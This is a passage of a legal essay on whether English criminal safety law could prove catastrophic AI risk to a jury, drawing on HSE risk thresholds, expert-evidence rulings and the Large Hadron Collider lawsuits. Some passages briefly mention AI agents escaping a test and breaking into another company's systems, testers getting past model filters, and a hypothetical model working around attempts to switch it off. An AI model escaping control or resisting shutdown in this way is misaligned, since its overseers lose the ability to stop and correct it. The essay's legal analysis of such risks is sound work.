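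Two well-known figures in American law for judging whether a risk is significant come from a dispute over benzene, which causes leukaemia. In the late 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, tried to cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. It assumed that no amount of a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the new limit in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980) because OSHA had not found a significant risk to remove. Justice Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly breathing petrol vapour had a one-in-a-thousand chance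 of being fatal.

These were illustrations, a million times apart, and Stevens did not say where between them a risk becomes significant. The case was also about when a regulator may make new rules, not about criminal guilt. But the U.S. Supreme Court did not accept assumptions as a substitute for findings about the risk, and a British prosecutor who said only that nobody had proved a model safe would fail for much the same reason.

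### The risk to one person and the risk to a country

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) contains the nearest thing Britain has to official thresholds. It divides risks into broadly acceptable, tolerable and unacceptable. HSE considers a risk broadly acceptable if an individual's chance of dying from it is no more than 1 in a million per year. It considers a risk unacceptable if that chance is above 1 in 1,000 per year for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them.

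These are guidelines for HSE's own decisions and do not define a material risk. HSE says businesses must take reasonably practicable precautions even when the risk is below 1 in a million. The document is old, but HSE says on its current website that the framework's principles "have not altered" and that it still relies on them.

The following table converts the numbers to deaths per 100,000 people. The periods differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

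| Risk | Deaths per 100,000 people | Period | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene illustration | 100 | Regular exposure | Might well be significant |
| Squibb's workers | About 90 | Lifetime, after one job | Conviction upheld, likelihood low |
| Faltec's neighbours | 0 to 40 | One outbreak | Guilty plea, likelihood medium |
| HSE's limit for the public | 10 | Each year | Unacceptable above this |
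| HSE's lower boundary | 0.1 | Each year | Broadly acceptable below this |
| Mrs Johnstone's office work | 0.022 | Lifetime | Civil claim failed because the relative increase was too small |

These figures all describe the danger to one person. HSE has a separate criterion for societal risk, the risk of accidents that kill many people at once. It proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. HSE based this on the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Ministers had judged the risk there just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam. A court could not simply apply it to an AI model, but it is an example of how a regulator assesses rare disasters.

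An invented example shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose an activity has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 people in a country of 68 million, and everyone is equally likely to be a victim. The numbers are not an estimate of the risk from AI.

- Average deaths per year: 100,000 ÷ 1,000 = 100.
- Each person's yearly risk: 100 ÷ 68,000,000, or about 1.5 in a million.

Each person's risk is only slightly above HSE's "broadly acceptable" boundary, and HSE's limit for the public is nearly 70 times higher. The risk is about twice that of being killed by gas in Britain in the late 1990s, which was 1 in 1.5 million a year. A defence lawyer would present the danger this way, and most people would not worry about it.

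Measured as a societal risk, the same activity far exceeds HSE's limit. It would cause a disaster five times as often as HSE tolerates for an accident with 50 deaths, and the disaster would kill 2,000 times as many people. One simple extension of the criterion reduces the tolerable frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. The limit for 100,000 deaths would then be once in 10 million years, and the activity would cause such a disaster 10,000 times as often.

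The individual measure gives strange results when one event threatens everybody. If the country had 680 million people and the disaster still killed 100,000, each person's risk would fall to 0.15 in a million, which HSE would call broadly acceptable. The developer could then say that its activity had become ten times safer, even though the death toll would be the same.

In Squibb's case, each worker faced a risk of about 1 in 1,100, roughly 600 times the yearly risk in the example. But if the crew had ten members, the expected number of deaths would be only 0.009. A court that looked only at individual risk would take the demolition job much more seriously than an activity expected to kill 100 people a year.

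The average of 100 deaths a year can mislead too, because no year would have 100 deaths. In most years nobody would die. Even after ten years, the chance that the disaster had happened would be only about 1%, so nobody could check the 1-in-1,000 figure by counting deaths.

### Does severity help to make a risk material?

If the severity of a disaster matters only in deciding what was reasonably practicable, a jury that was not sure there was a material risk would acquit the developer without considering the 100,000 deaths.

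There is good support for considering severity only when deciding what precautions to require, not when deciding whether a risk exists. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance on sites where major accidents could happen, quotes a principle that judgments about gross disproportion, which affect how much a company must spend on precautions, should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". HSE has also been cautious about relying on numbers of deaths alone. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* records that HSE's policy at the time was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, but to look for cheaper voluntary improvements.

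Considering severity too early is also dangerous, because a prosecutor could make almost any story look serious by imagining a worse ending. If a disaster would kill all 68 million people in the country, even a 1-in-68-million chance each year means one death a year on average.

Ignoring severity altogether would be worse, though. The number of people who could die bears on whether a risk is trivial, even if it doesn't make the risk any less fanciful. Section 3 protects the public as well as individuals, and it would be odd to call a danger trivial because it was spread over the whole country. HSE similarly treats a hazard as significant unless it raises no societal concerns and the risk is extremely low or negligible compared with everyday risks.

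On this view, the prosecution would first need evidence of how the disaster could happen, like the expert evidence about Exolum's clamp. HSE similarly assesses uncertain hazards by constructing "credible scenarios" that reflect what could happen in reality. If the evidence showed that the danger was more than fanciful, the jury could then consider the number of potential victims when deciding whether the danger was trivial. No court has decided whether a jury may do this under section 3, but this approach fits the words of the test better than multiplying every imagined disaster by its death toll or looking only at the average person's risk.

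Severity would count again, and much more heavily, when the developer had to justify its precautions. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million for cost-benefit analysis, and more for risks people are especially averse to. At that price, removing the risk in the example would be worth at least £100 million a year. To justify doing less, the developer would have to show that removing the risk would cost grossly more than that.

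## Can a risk be proved to a jury when experts disagree about it?

A prosecutor accusing a developer of exposing the public to a catastrophic risk would have to persuade the judge twice and then the jury. The judge would first decide whether the prosecution's experts could give their opinions. After they testified, the developer could ask the judge to stop the case for lack of evidence. If the judge refused, the jury would have to be sure that the risk existed, perhaps after hearing the defence's experts say it did not.

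### Which opinions may the jury hear?

Chapter 7 of the Criminal Practice Directions, *Expert Evidence*, sets four conditions for admitting an expert's opinion. The opinion must be relevant to an issue in the case, tell the court something it probably doesn't know, come from a witness competent to give it, and be "sufficiently reliable to be admitted".

An argument about AI would mostly concern reliability. The directions list nine factors, including the quality of the data, the validity of the method, the margin of uncertainty, what other specialists think of the material and where the opinion lies in the range of expert opinion. Judges must also watch for flaws such as an unjustifiable assumption or an insufficiently tested hypothesis. *Explaining and Trusting Expert Evidence* (Ward, 2020) reports that in 2011 the Law Commission recommended making similar factors statutory conditions. The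 directions say only that a court "may" take them into account.

A researcher who has spent three months trying to make a model help with a dangerous virus can say how often she succeeded, and another researcher can repeat the work. A colleague's estimate of a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 has no comparable data behind it, and a judge might well keep it from the jury.

An expert can give an opinion without statistics. *R v Dlugosz* (2013) dealt with three appeals about samples that contained several people's DNA. Nearly all the components of each defendant's profile were in the mixture, but the experts could not calculate the odds of a stranger matching it. The defence argued that they should therefore not say how significant the match was. The Court of Appeal held that they could if the opinion had another sufficiently reliable basis, such as long experience set out in full in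 the expert's report. The jury must also be told very clearly that the opinion has no statistical basis and is of more limited help. The court accepted that such opinions are subjective, and knew of research in which 17 DNA scientists had examined the same mixed profile and reached varying conclusions.

The court also quoted an earlier judgment that preferred experts to grade their opinions in words, because numbers might make the jury think the opinions were based on measurements. An AI expert might therefore do better to explain why a danger is real than to put its probability at 5%. But one of the DNA experts could draw on experience of reporting on nearly 1,000 cases, many with weak, mixed samples. People who test AI models have similar experience of getting past filters, but nobody has experience of AI catastrophes.

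A developer might call a witness who dismisses the whole subject as speculation. The defence did something similar in *R v Hedges* (2025), a murder case. A dentist, Philip Marsden, had examined a probable bite mark on a child and said that one of the two suspects could have made it and the other could not. Professor Iain Pretty argued for the defence that no court should ever admit bite-mark comparisons. He cited a draft American government report that found the field lacked a sufficient scientific foundation, and a study in which odontologists (forensic dentists) disagreed with one another and sometimes with their own earlier answers.

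The judge let Marsden give evidence, and the Court of Appeal approved. Pretty had not looked at the photographs, and he had left out publications that answered his criticisms. Many participants in the study were students or beginners, and the experienced ones disagreed much less. Marsden had been careful not to claim that he could identify the biter. An AI expert would similarly be safer saying "this model gave usable help with these steps" than "this model will cause a pandemic".

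Secrecy could be a more practical obstacle. *An essential guide to the admissibility of expert evidence in regulatory prosecutions* (Green and Adams, 2025) warns that a court is likely to exclude expert evidence if poor disclosure prevents the judge and jury from assessing it properly. A full record of a test for biological misuse might contain dangerous instructions, and the tester may have promised the developer confidentiality. The court could restrict who saw the record, but the defence's experts would still need to check it. Secrecy is less of a problem when the developer is the defendant, because it can run the tests again on its own model.

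### When must the judge stop the case?

The test comes from the case of George Galbraith, who was tried over a fight in the bar of a London yacht club in 1978 in which one man was stabbed to death. Galbraith said he had been downstairs in the lavatory. One witness described an armed man who looked like Galbraith, but failed to pick him out at an identification parade. Another witness, the doorman, agreed that he might have been mistaken. The trial judge let the jury decide, and it convicted Galbraith.

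In *Regina v. Galbraith* (1981), the Court of Appeal said that a judge must stop a case if there is no evidence that the defendant committed the crime, or if the prosecution's evidence, "taken at its highest", could not properly support a conviction. But if the strength of the prosecution's evidence depends on whether a witness is reliable, and one possible view of the facts supports a conviction, the jury must decide.

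This makes it hard for a developer to stop a trial just by pointing to distinguished sceptics, because the jury might reasonably prefer the prosecution's expert. The Court of Appeal took the same approach in a 2012 safety case about asbestos removal in a department store. According to the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association's summary, the court decided that whether there was a material risk was a question for the jury.

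A prosecution can still fail because its own experts say too little. In *R v P (2010)*, a prosecution for shaking a child, the medical evidence about one of the injuries pointed either to an unknown cause or to some sort of trauma. The judge ruled that there was no case to answer, and the Court of Appeal agreed. An AI expert who said only that a model might be dangerous, and that nobody could tell, would leave the prosecution in a similar position.

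Judges occasionally stop a trial because experts disagree. Your Expert Witness' *Mother acquitted over too much doubt in 'shaken baby' expert evidence* reports that Judge Timothy Pontius ordered an Old Bailey jury to acquit Fatima Miah of killing her baby son. He saw no evidence that could make the jury sure the prosecution's experts were right, though he called this unusual.

The prosecution can still lose after a judge lets a case go to the jury. In *R v LEJ* (2026), the Court of Appeal held that a judge had been wrong to stop a teacher's trial over inconsistencies in a pupil's account, since a reasonable jury could have believed her. A new jury acquitted the teacher.

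### What is left of *Cannings*?

Three of Angela Cannings's four children died in infancy. In 2002 a jury convicted her of murdering two of them, Jason and Matthew. The prosecution said she had smothered them, but there was no physical sign of smothering. She argued that they had died naturally, though neither she nor her experts could say why.

The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions and gave its reasons in *R v Cannings* (2004). Three unexplained deaths in one family are very rare, and some doctors treated such deaths as unnatural unless somebody could find a natural cause. The court rejected that starting point, saying that if investigators have excluded every known cause, "the cause remains unknown". New research had also suggested a realistic possibility of a genetic problem in the family.

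The court then warned prosecutors that where a trial depends "exclusively or almost exclusively" on a serious disagreement between reputable experts, it "will often be unwise, and therefore unsafe, to proceed". The warning was about cases like that one, in a field the court described as still at the frontiers of knowledge. The court wanted evidence beyond the experts' opinions that somebody had deliberately harmed a child. It accepted that some guilty parents might go free as a result, because even a high probability of guilt is not enough to convict.

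In the same judgment, the court said there had plainly been a case for Mrs Cannings to answer. So expert disagreement can make a conviction unsafe even when it isn't serious enough for the judge to stop the trial.

Defence lawyers made too much of the warning. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, people took *Cannings* to mean that disagreement between experts neutralised the prosecution's case unless there was independent evidence. In *R v Kai-Whitewind* (2005), the Court of Appeal called this the "overblown 'Cannings' argument". A mother had appealed against her conviction for murdering her baby, and the experts disagreed about how he had died. She had found it difficult to bond with him, may have delayed reporting his death and had chosen not to give evidence. The case summary *Kai-Whitewind, Regina v* says the court compared the jury's task to deciding between pathologists who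 disagree about an alleged strangulation. LCCSA's summary (2005) says that, unlike in *Cannings*, there was enough additional evidence to justify the verdict.

*R v Henderson* (2010), which decided three appeals about shaken babies, gave judges more detailed instructions. The court quashed one defendant's convictions and upheld the other two defendants'. The Law Gazette's *Expert evidence* reports the court's advice. Juries can decide between experts, but the judge should identify reasons that would justify accepting or rejecting each opinion. A jury must not convict unless the evidence excludes any realistic possibility of an unknown cause. If the medical science is still developing and the prosecution depends on expert opinion, the judge should remind the jury to be especially cautious.

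A developer would certainly quote *Cannings*, since AI safety is a young field whose experts seriously disagree. The case would also help the developer against a prosecutor who said only that nobody had proved the model safe, since failing to find a natural cause of death doesn't establish murder.

But the experts in *Cannings* disagreed about whether the alleged killings had happened at all. Under section 3, doubts about whether a disaster has happened or will happen are not doubts about guilt. A prosecutor could also use evidence other than opinion, such as test records, internal emails and logs of what an AI agent did. The CPS's *Expert Evidence* tells prosecutors to treat expert opinion as only one tool for proving a case, and relying on it alone here would be reckless.

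### Do the experts disagree about whether there is a risk, or how big it is?

The practice directions require the experts to discuss the case before the trial unless this is unnecessary. They then sign a statement of what they agree on, what they disagree on and why. Neither side may encourage its expert to avoid agreement. The statement would be very useful in an AI case, because two experts who argue about AI in public may both accept that a particular model is dangerous.

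Suppose the prosecution's expert puts the chance that criminals will use a model to kill at least 1,000 people in the next year at 5%, and the defence's expert puts it at 0.1%. Even the lower figure means an average of at least one death a year. If the jurors are sure that the chance is at least 0.1%, they only have to decide whether a risk of that size is material, not which expert is right. The Court of Appeal treated a similar chance of death as material in *Squibb*, though that case concerned the risk to individual workers.

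The defence's expert could still help the developer by explaining that he gave 0.1% only because he never gives anything a probability of zero. He would then have said almost nothing about this model. The judges in *Cannings* heard "never say never" from many experts and said that it did not normally justify fanciful doubts about expert evidence, and it shouldn't justify treating a fanciful risk as real either. But if he means that the model would help a poisoner and that few poisoners would try, he has accepted that there is a way for the harm to happen.

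Once the jury is sure there is a material risk, uncertainty about its size hurts the developer, because the developer has to justify its precautions. If the jurors can't decide whether the risk is 5% or 0.1%, and the missing safeguard would be worth its cost only at the higher figure, they must convict.

Now suppose that in a loss-of-control case, the defence's expert says the scenario is incoherent because a program has no desires, so it makes no sense to say that it would resist being switched off. The prosecution's expert still says 5%, and the jurors think each expert is equally likely to be right. Averaging 5% and zero gives 2.5%, which is 25 times the figure that both experts accepted in the misuse case. An insurer would take that seriously, but the jury must acquit because it isn't sure that there is any risk at all. A developer could therefore be acquitted over a much larger danger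 than one that would lead to a conviction, because half the experts reject the larger one and everybody accepts the smaller.

The prosecution might reply that not knowing is itself dangerous. If a company left a sealed box in a railway station with an even chance that it contained a bomb, most people would say the company had exposed passengers to a risk, even if the box turned out to be empty. Similarly, there was a case to answer in *Exolum* although the leak turned out to be small. But everyone in *Exolum* knew that clamps can fail and that petrol burns, whereas the sceptic in the AI case denies that the alleged harm is possible. A court would probably want evidence that this kind of harm can happen before it treated ignorance as a risk.

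The prosecution would do better to attack the claim of incoherence directly. If logs show a model repeatedly working around attempts to stop it, the jury doesn't need to decide whether it had desires. A sceptic who had never examined the model could also face the same criticism as Professor Pretty did over the bite marks. The jury could then reject the sceptic's opinion for a good reason, as *Henderson* requires.

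### Who would count as an expert?

According to a practice note from the legal publisher Lexis+, a judge considers whether an expert's opinion falls within a body of knowledge organised enough to be reliable, and whether the witness has learned that knowledge through study or experience. No single profession covers every step from a chatbot to a mass-casualty attack. A machine learning researcher can explain how a filter fails but may know nothing about growing a virus, while a biosecurity specialist may know nothing about filters. Under the practice directions, judges should consider how far an opinion relies on material outside the expert's own field, so the prosecution would need several witnesses, each covering some of the steps.

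The defence would say that many machine learning researchers who warn about catastrophe work for organisations whose funders already believe in it, and the prosecution could say that many sceptics own shares in AI companies or hope to work for one. Experts must disclose conflicts of interest, but a conflict does not automatically disqualify them. *Legal obligations*, official guidance for expert witnesses, also says that a witness must not act as an advocate, which would be a problem for anyone who has spent years campaigning for or against AI regulation.

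Biosecurity specialists draw on a longer-established science. They can say which mistakes usually make amateurs fail and whether the model's advice would correct those mistakes. The defence would ask how many would-be attackers they had studied, and the answer would usually be very few.

Superforecasters, people whose predictions have scored unusually well in forecasting tournaments, have the best claim to a track record. But those scores mostly come from ordinary political and economic questions settled within a year or two. A forecaster who gave the jurors an overall probability of disaster would also come close to deciding the issue for them. The judge might admit such evidence to show how informed people weigh the risk, or exclude it as a guess by someone with no specialist knowledge of the model.

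A developer's staff know the most about its model. The jury would discount an employee's assurance that the model was safe, since the employee depends on the company for a salary and perhaps owns shares in it. A warning the employee had sent to managers before anyone thought of a prosecution would be far more persuasive. Officials from the AI Security Institute would seem more independent, but the Institute might be reluctant to give evidence against a company whose goodwill it needs.

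Since the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Fourth Amendment to the Criminal Practice Directions 2023* (2025), experts have also had to disclose past adverse findings, even resolved ones, and any material warning from a professional or regulatory body. This works well for forensic laboratories, which have a regulator to issue warnings. People who test AI models have no equivalent regulator, so a clean record would be much weaker evidence of their reliability.

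### Would an American court or a civil court be different?

American federal judges check expert evidence under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). In *Daubert*, the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to consider whether anyone had tested the expert's theory, whether other scientists had reviewed it, the method's error rate and how widely specialists accepted it. The English factors are similar. But since December 2023, Rule 702 has expressly required whoever calls the expert to show that the opinion more likely than not meets the rule's standard. An estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe would be hard to get admitted under either system, because nobody knows the error rate of such estimates.

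The standard of proof would probably make more difference. In an English civil case, the court would only have to find it more likely than not that there was a risk. Suppose a civil judge thought it 60% likely that the expert who said 5% was right, and 40% likely that the scenario was incoherent. The judge would find that the risk existed, but a criminal jury with the same view would have to acquit.

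## How have courts treated disasters that have never happened?

The closest precedent is a set of lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator under the French-Swiss border. The claimants feared it would destroy the Earth and wanted judges to step in before it reached full power. They lost in the United States and Germany, but no court held a trial on whether the danger was real.

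### Black holes near Geneva

In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in the federal District Court of Hawaii over the Large Hadron Collider. The defendants included the US Department of Energy and CERN, the European organisation that runs the collider. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor summarised the three disasters they thought possible. A runaway reaction might turn the planet into a "strangelet", a lump of a hypothetical form of matter. A microscopic black hole might swallow the planet. Or the collider might create a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole, which would set off a different runaway reaction.

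The US government relied on a safety review commissioned by CERN, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). Ellis and colleagues argued mainly from cosmic rays, which are particles from space that sometimes collide with more energy than anything in the LHC. They estimated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays of at least LHC energy had struck the Earth since it formed. Those collisions were equivalent to running the LHC's entire planned programme about 100,000 times, and they did not destroy the Earth.

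The reviewers acknowledged a weakness in the comparison. Anything a cosmic ray creates is moving very fast and might pass through the planet, whereas a black hole from the collider could be slow enough to stay. They answered that the Earth would have stopped any electrically charged black hole, however fast it was moving. A neutral one might have escaped from the Earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop it, and those stars have survived too. Physicists also expected such black holes to evaporate almost immediately by giving off Hawking radiation, though no experiment had directly detected it. The five reviewers, four of whom worked in CERN's own theory division, concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat".

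### The American judges never reached the physics

Gillmor could hear the case only if the US government's part in the collider was a "major Federal action", because only then did American law require an environmental study. The government had contributed $531 million, less than 10% of the construction cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. She decided this was not enough and dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction.

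The claimants also relied on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should not wait for full scientific certainty before guarding against serious harm. They took it from European policy documents, which Gillmor held had no force in American law. She accepted that scientists disagreed about the collider, but said Congress did not intend the environmental statute as a way for them to continue their debate in federal court.

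Wagner appealed, and in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) the Ninth Circuit held that he lacked standing, meaning the right to bring the case. He needed to show a credible threat of harm, and "speculative fear of future harm" was not enough. Even if he had shown one, the court said, the lack of an American environmental study would not cause the Earth's destruction, and an order against the US government would not stop CERN, which he had never properly served with the claim.

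Only the remark about speculative fear in the appeal decision bears on the risk. In it, the judges were describing what Wagner had alleged. They did not discuss the cosmic rays, and their decision is not a binding precedent even in America. A developer charged under section 3 could make little use of either ruling, because HSE doesn't have to be a potential victim to prosecute, and the defendant would be the company in control of the model.

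### Germany's judges asked how it would happen

A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, asked the German courts to make Germany, a CERN member, press for a limit on the collider's energy. She said that, at worst, the planet had less than five years left, and argued that the limit should stay until experiments had disproved the danger.

In BVerfG (2010), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to take up a woman's complaint that an atom smasher could destroy the world. According to the translation in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the judges wanted "a coherent account" of how the disaster would happen, and she could not provide one. Some of the ideas she relied on, such as an "atto-quasar", were unpublished and had not been worked out even in outline. The scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted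 their models, which depended on many uncertain assumptions. Most physicists who had studied the question ruled those assumptions out.

This decision was also about whether she could bring the case, but the judges had to say what would count as a real danger, and their test was quite demanding of governments. Under it, the greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If a catastrophe could happen in an intelligible way, and scientists are discussing it or cannot completely exclude it, the state must take suitable precautions and stop anything it is doing to help create the risk.

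However, the complainant still had to explain how the feared disaster would happen, no matter how large it was. The judges pointed out that otherwise anybody could block a research project by inventing a catastrophe to suit it. They expected her at least to address the published arguments against her theory, and held that a general distrust of physics was not a reasonable doubt.

The judges took much of this from the Kalkar decision of 1978, in which the same court upheld the law for licensing nuclear power stations in a case about a fast-breeder reactor. As the BVerfG restated the Kalkar standard, science and technology must make an apocalyptic accident practically impossible. Citizens must bear any uncertainty that remains beyond the limits of human knowledge, which German lawyers call residual risk. The judges considered the collider case different because the government denied that the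 collider created any hazard, whereas everyone in Kalkar agreed that radioactivity could kill and the dispute was about whether engineers could contain it.

### What if the safety argument is wrong?

CERN's physicists did not publish a probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five reviewers, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference.

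Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a figure at face value. It is the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound, and the argument might not be. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. The overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. Their example is a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe.

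- Contribution if the argument is sound: 0.999 × 1 in a billion, or about 1 in a billion.
- Contribution if it is flawed: 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million.

The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. On the same assumptions, Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ would also become one in a million, and an even smaller estimate would make no difference. For a disaster that killed all 6.5 billion people alive at the time, a one-in-a-million chance means 6,500 deaths on average.

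A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Physicists also make serious mistakes, even when they know the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 because they had neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium. An earlier American collider ran for five years under a safety report that treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. Two researchers then noticed that observers would find their own planet intact even if such disasters were common, because nobody is left to observe the destroyed planets. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still extremely small.

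A safety case is less vulnerable to a flawed argument if it rests on several independent ones. The LHC would be dangerous only if the theory that small black holes evaporate were wrong, the black holes lost their electric charge, and the reasoning about dense stars also failed. Ord and colleagues praised this approach but still wanted someone to estimate how likely the whole case was to be flawed before CERN relied on it.

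One objection is that the formula could make any far-fetched danger look material, because the probability is never zero. Nobody can prove, for example, that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that where there is no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to do so, and the two dangers cancel out.

This resolves the pencil example but leaves a serious problem for a court. The result depends heavily on P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails, and Ord and colleagues accept that we have very little idea of its value for the LHC. If it is 1 in 1,000, their example gives an overall chance of disaster of one in a million. If it is one in a billion, the report's original figure hardly changes. A prosecutor who picked the higher number without evidence would be asking the jury to convict on a guess.

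The formula makes the most difference to very small estimates. If an argument puts the risk at 10%, allowing for a small chance of error barely changes it. A related worry, known as "Pascal's mugging", is that a large enough imagined harm could justify almost any precaution, however unlikely the harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this worry is not really relevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. The claimed probabilities are indeed far from tiny, but a jury would still need a reason to believe them. The formula would also require an expert who reached 90% by a long chain of reasoning to lower the figure to allow for a mistake in the chain.

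In an AI case, the formula would be most useful against a developer's own assurances. Suppose a developer calculates a one-in-a-million chance that its model will cause a catastrophe. If there is a 5% chance that the calculation is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance of catastrophe is about 1 in 2,000. The prosecution would need evidence for both percentages, such as earlier safety assessments that proved wrong and test results showing what the model could do without its safeguards.

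### Leaded petrol and other unfinished science

Regulators have often persuaded courts to let them act on incomplete evidence. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in stages. The law allowed this if emissions "will endanger the public health". Lead was known to be poisonous in high concentrations, and people could absorb it from the air. But they also took it in from food and old paint, so isolating the effect of car exhausts was practically impossible. The manufacturers argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable.

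In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit upheld limits on lead in gasoline by five votes to four. Judge Skelly Wright wrote that danger depends on both probability and severity, so the public can be endangered by "a lesser risk of a greater harm" as well as by a greater risk of a lesser harm. One manufacturer objected that the damage from plagues and storms was known from experience, while the damage from exhaust fumes was not. Wright replied that a new threat has no past disasters to learn from, and that Congress had wanted to prevent the disasters that would provide that experience.

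The EPA could rely on trends, imperfect data and theory, provided its conclusion was rational, but not on "hunches or wild guesses". Wright also said the trade-off between probability and severity must have reasonable limits. In an earlier case, the same court had let nuclear regulators give only minimal consideration to the worst kind of reactor accident because it was very unlikely.

The manufacturers also argued that the EPA had to show that lead from petrol was dangerous "in and of itself", without counting the lead people absorbed from other sources. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, comparing this to measuring the harm done by the fifteenth sleeping pill alone when a suicidal person swallows them one after another. An AI developer might similarly argue that its model added only a little to what criminals could learn from textbooks, but it would face the same reply if that addition made an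 attack possible.

Wright relied on *Reserve Mining* (1975), another appeals court's ruling on a company that was dumping asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, which supplied nearby towns with drinking water. The court had only what it called an "acceptable but unproved medical theory" that swallowing the fibres caused cancer, but it still found that the waste endangered health. Because the risk was somewhat remote, the court gave the company a reasonable time to stop rather than ordering an immediate halt.

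The EU's Court of First Instance took a similar position in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). The EU had banned the use of an antibiotic, virginiamycin, to make farm animals grow faster, because resistant bacteria might spread to people and make related medicines useless. The EU's own scientific committee had advised that there was no immediate risk, but the court upheld the ban. It said that EU institutions may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning one based on conjecture, but need not wait for full proof if enough scientific evidence supports the concern.

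In the Australian case *Telstra Corporation v Hornsby Shire Council* (2006), residents of a Sydney suburb opposed a mobile phone mast because they feared its radiation. Justice Preston, of the New South Wales Land and Environment Court, held that the precautionary principle applies only if there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage and considerable scientific uncertainty about it. When both conditions are met, the developer must show that the threat does not exist or is negligible. Preston found no such threat because the mast's emissions would be far below the national safety limit. Uncertainty about harm was not enough to shift the burden of proof to Telstra, which won the case.

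### How does AI compare with the collider?

The losing side in the collider and phone mast cases could not show a mechanism for the harm that was consistent with accepted science. For the collider to cause a disaster, a black hole would have had to form, fail to evaporate, lose its charge and grow quickly, even though no such black hole had ever destroyed a white dwarf. Misuse of AI is more like the Kalkar case, because nobody doubts that a virus can kill a great many people. The argument is about whether a model helps someone to make one and whether its safeguards will stop them.

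Loss of control falls somewhere between the Kalkar and collider cases. The early steps have already happened, since AI agents have escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems, but an AI system that nobody can stop is still conjecture. A prosecutor would have to describe the remaining steps in enough detail for the defence's experts to challenge them, a level of detail the German complainant never provided.

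AI developers also lack CERN's best evidence, which was that cosmic rays had already produced collisions like the collider's an enormous number of times without causing a disaster. There is no comparable natural record for frontier models. Developers can point out that earlier models caused no disaster, but those models were less capable, so their record is much weaker evidence against a plausible account of how a new one could cause a disaster.

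The EPA had a lot of partial evidence about lead, but no conclusive evidence. Researchers had measured lead in people's blood, in household dust and on children's hands, and had found more lead in the dust of homes near busy roads. The studies did not all agree. In an AI case, tests of what a particular model can do, and of how often its safeguards fail, could provide similar partial evidence. Without such tests, a prosecutor would have only theory, as the collider's opponents did.

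The German and American judges also deferred to the public bodies responsible for assessing the risk. The German government had concluded that the collider was safe, and the German courts accepted that it was entitled to rely on established science. The EPA had published its evidence and invited comments before concluding that leaded petrol was dangerous, and the American judges accepted that conclusion. AI developers can't cite a scientific consensus like the one about the collider, but a prosecutor would also lack a finding like the EPA's, since the warning from the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute was not about a particular model.

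Even an official finding would help a prosecutor less than it helped the EPA. Most of these cases were about whether a public body had acted lawfully, and none ended in a criminal conviction. In *Ethyl*, Wright declined to demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" from an expert regulator. A jury owes HSE no such deference and has to be sure that the risk exists. A prosecutor could still use Wright's view that a small chance of a terrible harm can count as a danger, but could not rely on his willingness to accept weaker proof of it.

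### A fine of $300

One American case did involve a penalty against a company, although a civil one. In 1971, O. C. Smith, a foreman at a building site in Virginia, was riding on the running board of a loader when it ran off a ramp. He jumped and it fell on him. The authorities fined his employer $300 under a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury.

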